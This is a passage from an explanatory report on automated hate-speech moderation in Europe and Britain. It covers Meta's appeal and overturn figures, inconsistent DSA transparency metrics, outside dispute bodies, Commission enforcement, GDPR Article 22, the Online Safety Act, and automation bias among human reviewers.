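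| Accounts closed | 108,743,431 | 97% | 3,802,328 | 861,537 (23%) |

Software made about half of the hateful conduct removals and nearly all the demotions, which reduce how many people see a post. Complaints about demotions were about four times as likely to succeed as complaints about removals. The figures can't distinguish between two explanations. Software may make more mistakes when it acts alone, or Meta may have less reason to defend demotions because it demotes posts that only might break its rules.

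Other categories give some support to the first explanation. Software made 94% of removals for adult nudity, and 55% of complaints about them succeeded. For violence and incitement, software made 11% of removals, and 16% of complaints succeeded. But judging nudity is a very different problem from judging threats, for people as well as software.

The reversals after complaints amount to 2.5% of all hateful conduct removals. The true error rate could be much higher, because there was only about one complaint for every five removals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, and that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Most of these appeals therefore had little to do with whether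 a post was illegal.

### Why the error rates are hard to compare

Meta measured accuracy by the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 18.5% in German. Meta cautions that some of the posts it restored had not been removed in error, and that some errors are never reversed. The high rate in Maltese could mean that the software handles Maltese badly, or that Maltese speakers complain more often.

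New EU templates required platforms to report precision and recall from the second half of 2025. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) welcomed the templates for making platforms easier to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports from eight platforms and found problems with all of them. These are some of the figures the platforms reported:

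| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's figures are taken literally, its software misses more than 99% of violations and is still almost 99% accurate. This is possible when violations are rare, as explained in the first section, but it is hard to believe that YouTube and X measured recall in the same way. A platform that counts only the violations it eventually found, rather than checking a random sample of all posts, will appear to catch nearly all violations. Like Meta's other averages, these figures do not separate hate speech from other violations.

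The platforms' entries in the database often contradict their own reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their database entries fully automated, while TikTok labelled 91% of its entries that way. X labelled almost none, although it acted on nearly all the posts in its entries on the day they appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider that speed implausible for manual work. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, excluding ads, but only 170,000 appear in the database.

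A regulator who wanted to know what share of Europe's hate speech removals software makes alone could not find out from these sources.

### What outside reviewers found

Dispute bodies provide an independent check on platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, mostly Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from April 2025 to March 2026. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. It overturned 45% of decisions to remove posts as hate speech (35 of 77) and 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433).

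In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

These percentages show that platforms leave up some hate speech and remove some permitted speech, even when users have objected strongly enough to seek outside help. They are not error rates for the platforms, because people who go to an outside body are likely to have stronger cases than those who give up, and 77 removals are a tiny sample.

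The centre could see the content in only 28% of the cases it decided. In the other 72%, the platform did not provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but the centre had not assessed whether the platform was right in those 7,378 cases.

This system helps users who have lost an account the least. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had reviewed fewer than 150 by the end of March, overturning 35% of them. In most of the others, platforms could not or would not provide the post that led to the suspension. The centre also does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it cannot help many people with complaints like those in the section on wrongful bans.

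Winning a case does not guarantee a remedy either. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes the centre as saying that platforms had rejected some of its decisions or not responded at all, and that most of the violating content in those cases was still online. Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time a hateful post may have reached its full audience.

### Enforcement against Meta's complaint system

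The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain an appeal or provide supporting evidence. A user who had quoted a slur to report it would have had no way to say so, and even a careful human reviewer would have seen only what the software had already judged.

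On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files. They will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.

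These changes should help people in the EU whose cases, like Hanson's and Rodney's, depend on information that is not in any post. But the announced changes do not set a standard for the review itself. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, says she wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year.

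The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean Meta was complying with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no open proceedings about Meta's moderation or complaint channels, but it can start new ones.

The European Commission has been more specific about reviewers in a different case. On 3 December, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements and listed adequate training and resources for human reviewers among the possible remedies. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The Commission could ask for similar improvements in the review of hate speech complaints, but it does not appear to have done so.

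### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to the first decision as well as the complaint and, unlike the Digital Services Act, it does not exempt small forums. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

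Deleting one comment would rarely have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. A permanent ban might, especially if the user depends on the account for income. The shop owner in Eindhoven who lost clients along with her account would have a much stronger argument than someone who lost an account they never used. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to a lighter penalty, after X's software had reduced the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used professionally. The ruling suggests that a ban on a professional account could qualify, although one district court's decision does not settle the question for the whole EU.

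A platform could argue that it needs automated bans to perform its contracts with millions of users. If a court agreed, the result would resemble the system under the Digital Services Act, in which software decides first and a person reviews the decision on request.

Article 22 also raises the question of how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

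Later that year, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply when a moderator bans nearly everyone a model scores above 0.9.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would make it easier for companies to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, by clarifying that it can be necessary even if a person could have made it. Companies would still have to offer human intervention where the current safeguards require it. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal, which does not appear to have become law.

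### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts pressure on platforms to find and remove illegal content, including some hate speech. Platforms must take it down swiftly once they know about it, and they should treat content as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a much lower standard than proof in a criminal court. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

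Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a provider that follows them counts as having met the relevant duties. The codes recommend some "proactive technology", software that looks for content without relying on user reports, such as tools that match uploads against known child abuse images. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending such technology to more areas, including grooming, fraud and content encouraging suicide. Providers would have to check that a tool was accurate, effective and free from bias, and have people review a suitable proportion of what it found.

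Hate speech was not a main target of that proposal. This seems sensible, because software can match a known abuse image against a database but has no similar way to check whether a post is hateful.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services of every size to have a complaints procedure, which must cover users whose posts the service removed as illegal. Unlike Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, it does not require a person to take part in deciding complaints. A volunteer forum in Leeds therefore needs a complaints procedure but could let software run it, while a small company's forum in Lyon does not need one under the Digital Services Act.

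British users can seek human review under data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR and allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as religious beliefs. People keep the right to object and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee clicking "confirm" on every ban should not count as meaningful involvement.

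### Whether a hurried reviewer is independent

Human review corrects a model's mistake only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. People often defer to the model instead, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

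The effect may differ in size for moderators, because they judge a different kind of material. But many moderators have less training than a radiologist and less time per case, and hate speech is harder to judge with certainty. These conditions would make it easier for them to accept the model's answer.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

share of errors corrected = (1 − d) × q

Here d is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the model's verdict without judging the post, and q is the share of errors the reviewer would correct when judging independently. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful bans, q was 80% and d was zero, so 200 people stayed banned. If reviewers deferred to the model in half the cases, 600 would stay banned. Both arrangements include a human reviewer and could satisfy a loose reading of Article 20.

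Meta's figures on speed give some reason for concern. The median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for an Article 16 notice on Facebook, which Meta says people handle. The complaints queue may be better staffed, so the shorter wait does not prove that reviews are careless or automated. But on Facebook alone, EU users made about 8 million complaints in six months about removed posts, posts left up and closed accounts. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 920 full-time reviewers working every day. Meta could afford that, but its published figures do not show how long anyone spends on a complaint.

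Reversal rates cannot show whether reviewers are independent either. Facebook reversed 12% of the hateful conduct removals that users complained about. This could mean most of the removals were right, or that reviewers tended to agree with the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe's reversal rate for hate speech removals was much higher, at 45%, but it comes from a few dozen disputes that users thought worth pursuing.

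A platform could test whether seeing the original verdict influences reviewers by hiding it in a random half of complaints. If reviewers reversed 12% of decisions when they could see the verdict and 20% when they could not, the verdict must be influencing them. Reviewers who could not see it might also restore more hate speech, so experts would need to check a sample from each half to see which half was decided better.

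Platforms could also add posts with known correct decisions to the queue, including wrongful removals, and measure how often reviewers decide correctly. A reviewer who approves every wrongful removal is not providing a meaningful second opinion, however long they spend on each case.

Even an independent reviewer needs to see the right information. In the case of the woman on the bus, the reviewer needs to see the whole post, the conversation around it and her explanation before seeing any score. It also helps if the reviewer knows that the rule has an exception for quoted slurs.
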